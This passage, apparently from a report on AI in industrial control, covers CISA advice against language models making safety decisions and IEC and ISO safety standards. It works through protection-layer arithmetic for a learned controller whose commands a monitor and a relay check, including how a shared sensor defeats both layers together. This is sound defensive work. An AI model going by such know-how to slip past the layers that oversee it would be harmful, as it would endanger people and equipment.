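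CISA is firmer about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. It reasons that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. xTRUCE is compatible with this advice as long as the language models only propose targets and a conventional optimiser enforces the limits. Letting a language model decide which safety limit to relax in an emergency would go against the advice.

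Voluntary advice gives an operator no power over a vendor that refuses these terms, but any term the vendor accepts becomes binding through the contract. Whether vendors will accept them is uncertain, and Australian electricity companies have had mixed results with inverter manufacturers.

### Independent protection layers

CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current AI standards mostly suit office and business computing. Older standards cover equipment whose failure can hurt people. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries. Both are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

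One of these methods is to place several protection layers between a dangerous event and an accident. Engineers estimate how often each layer fails when needed. If f is the number of dangerous events a year, and p₁ and p₂ are the layers' probabilities of failure, then

accidents per year = f × p₁ × p₂.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, so that no single fault can disable both.

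Suppose a learned controller gives one command a year that would overload a transformer. A monitor that checks commands fails to stop it 1 time in 100, and a relay that measures the current fails 1 time in 10. That gives 0.001 accidents a year (1 × 0.01 × 0.1), or one every 1,000 years.

If the monitor and the relay use the same current sensor, both may let an overload through when the sensor reads too low. Without evidence on how often this happens, the operator cannot claim any benefit from the relay, and the accident rate becomes 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one accident in 100 years. Evidence may let the operator claim some benefit. But if the sensor reads too low in 4 out of 1,000 overloads, the accident rate is at least one in 250 years, however many other layers rely on that sensor. As in the equipment room, a second sensor removes this particular problem.

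The learned controller gets no credit in this calculation because it is the source of the dangerous commands. BCOOLER's filter for outcome limits would get little or no credit, because the same wrong prediction could make a command look attractive and let it through the filter.

Standards bodies have begun to extend these methods to AI. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, considers AI in safety functions as part of the wider problem of making the whole system safe, according to Sharma and Pursiainen. One option it covers is surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that contain no AI, which is also how the transformer is protected here.

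The rate of dangerous commands is the weak point of such calculations, because an update can change it. If a new version issues ten dangerous commands a year instead of one, the independent layers allow one accident in 100 years, and the layers with the shared sensor allow one in ten years. Supporting even the figure of one a year would take about three years without a dangerous command, as with the cooling plants.

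The layers are easier to test than the overall accident rate. By the 3/n rule, about 300 simulated overloads without a failure would support the monitor's figure, and about 30 would support the relay's. Confirming a rate of one accident in 1,000 years by observation alone would take about 3,000 accident-free years. Some tests should feed both layers a false sensor reading, because layers that pass separately can still fail together.
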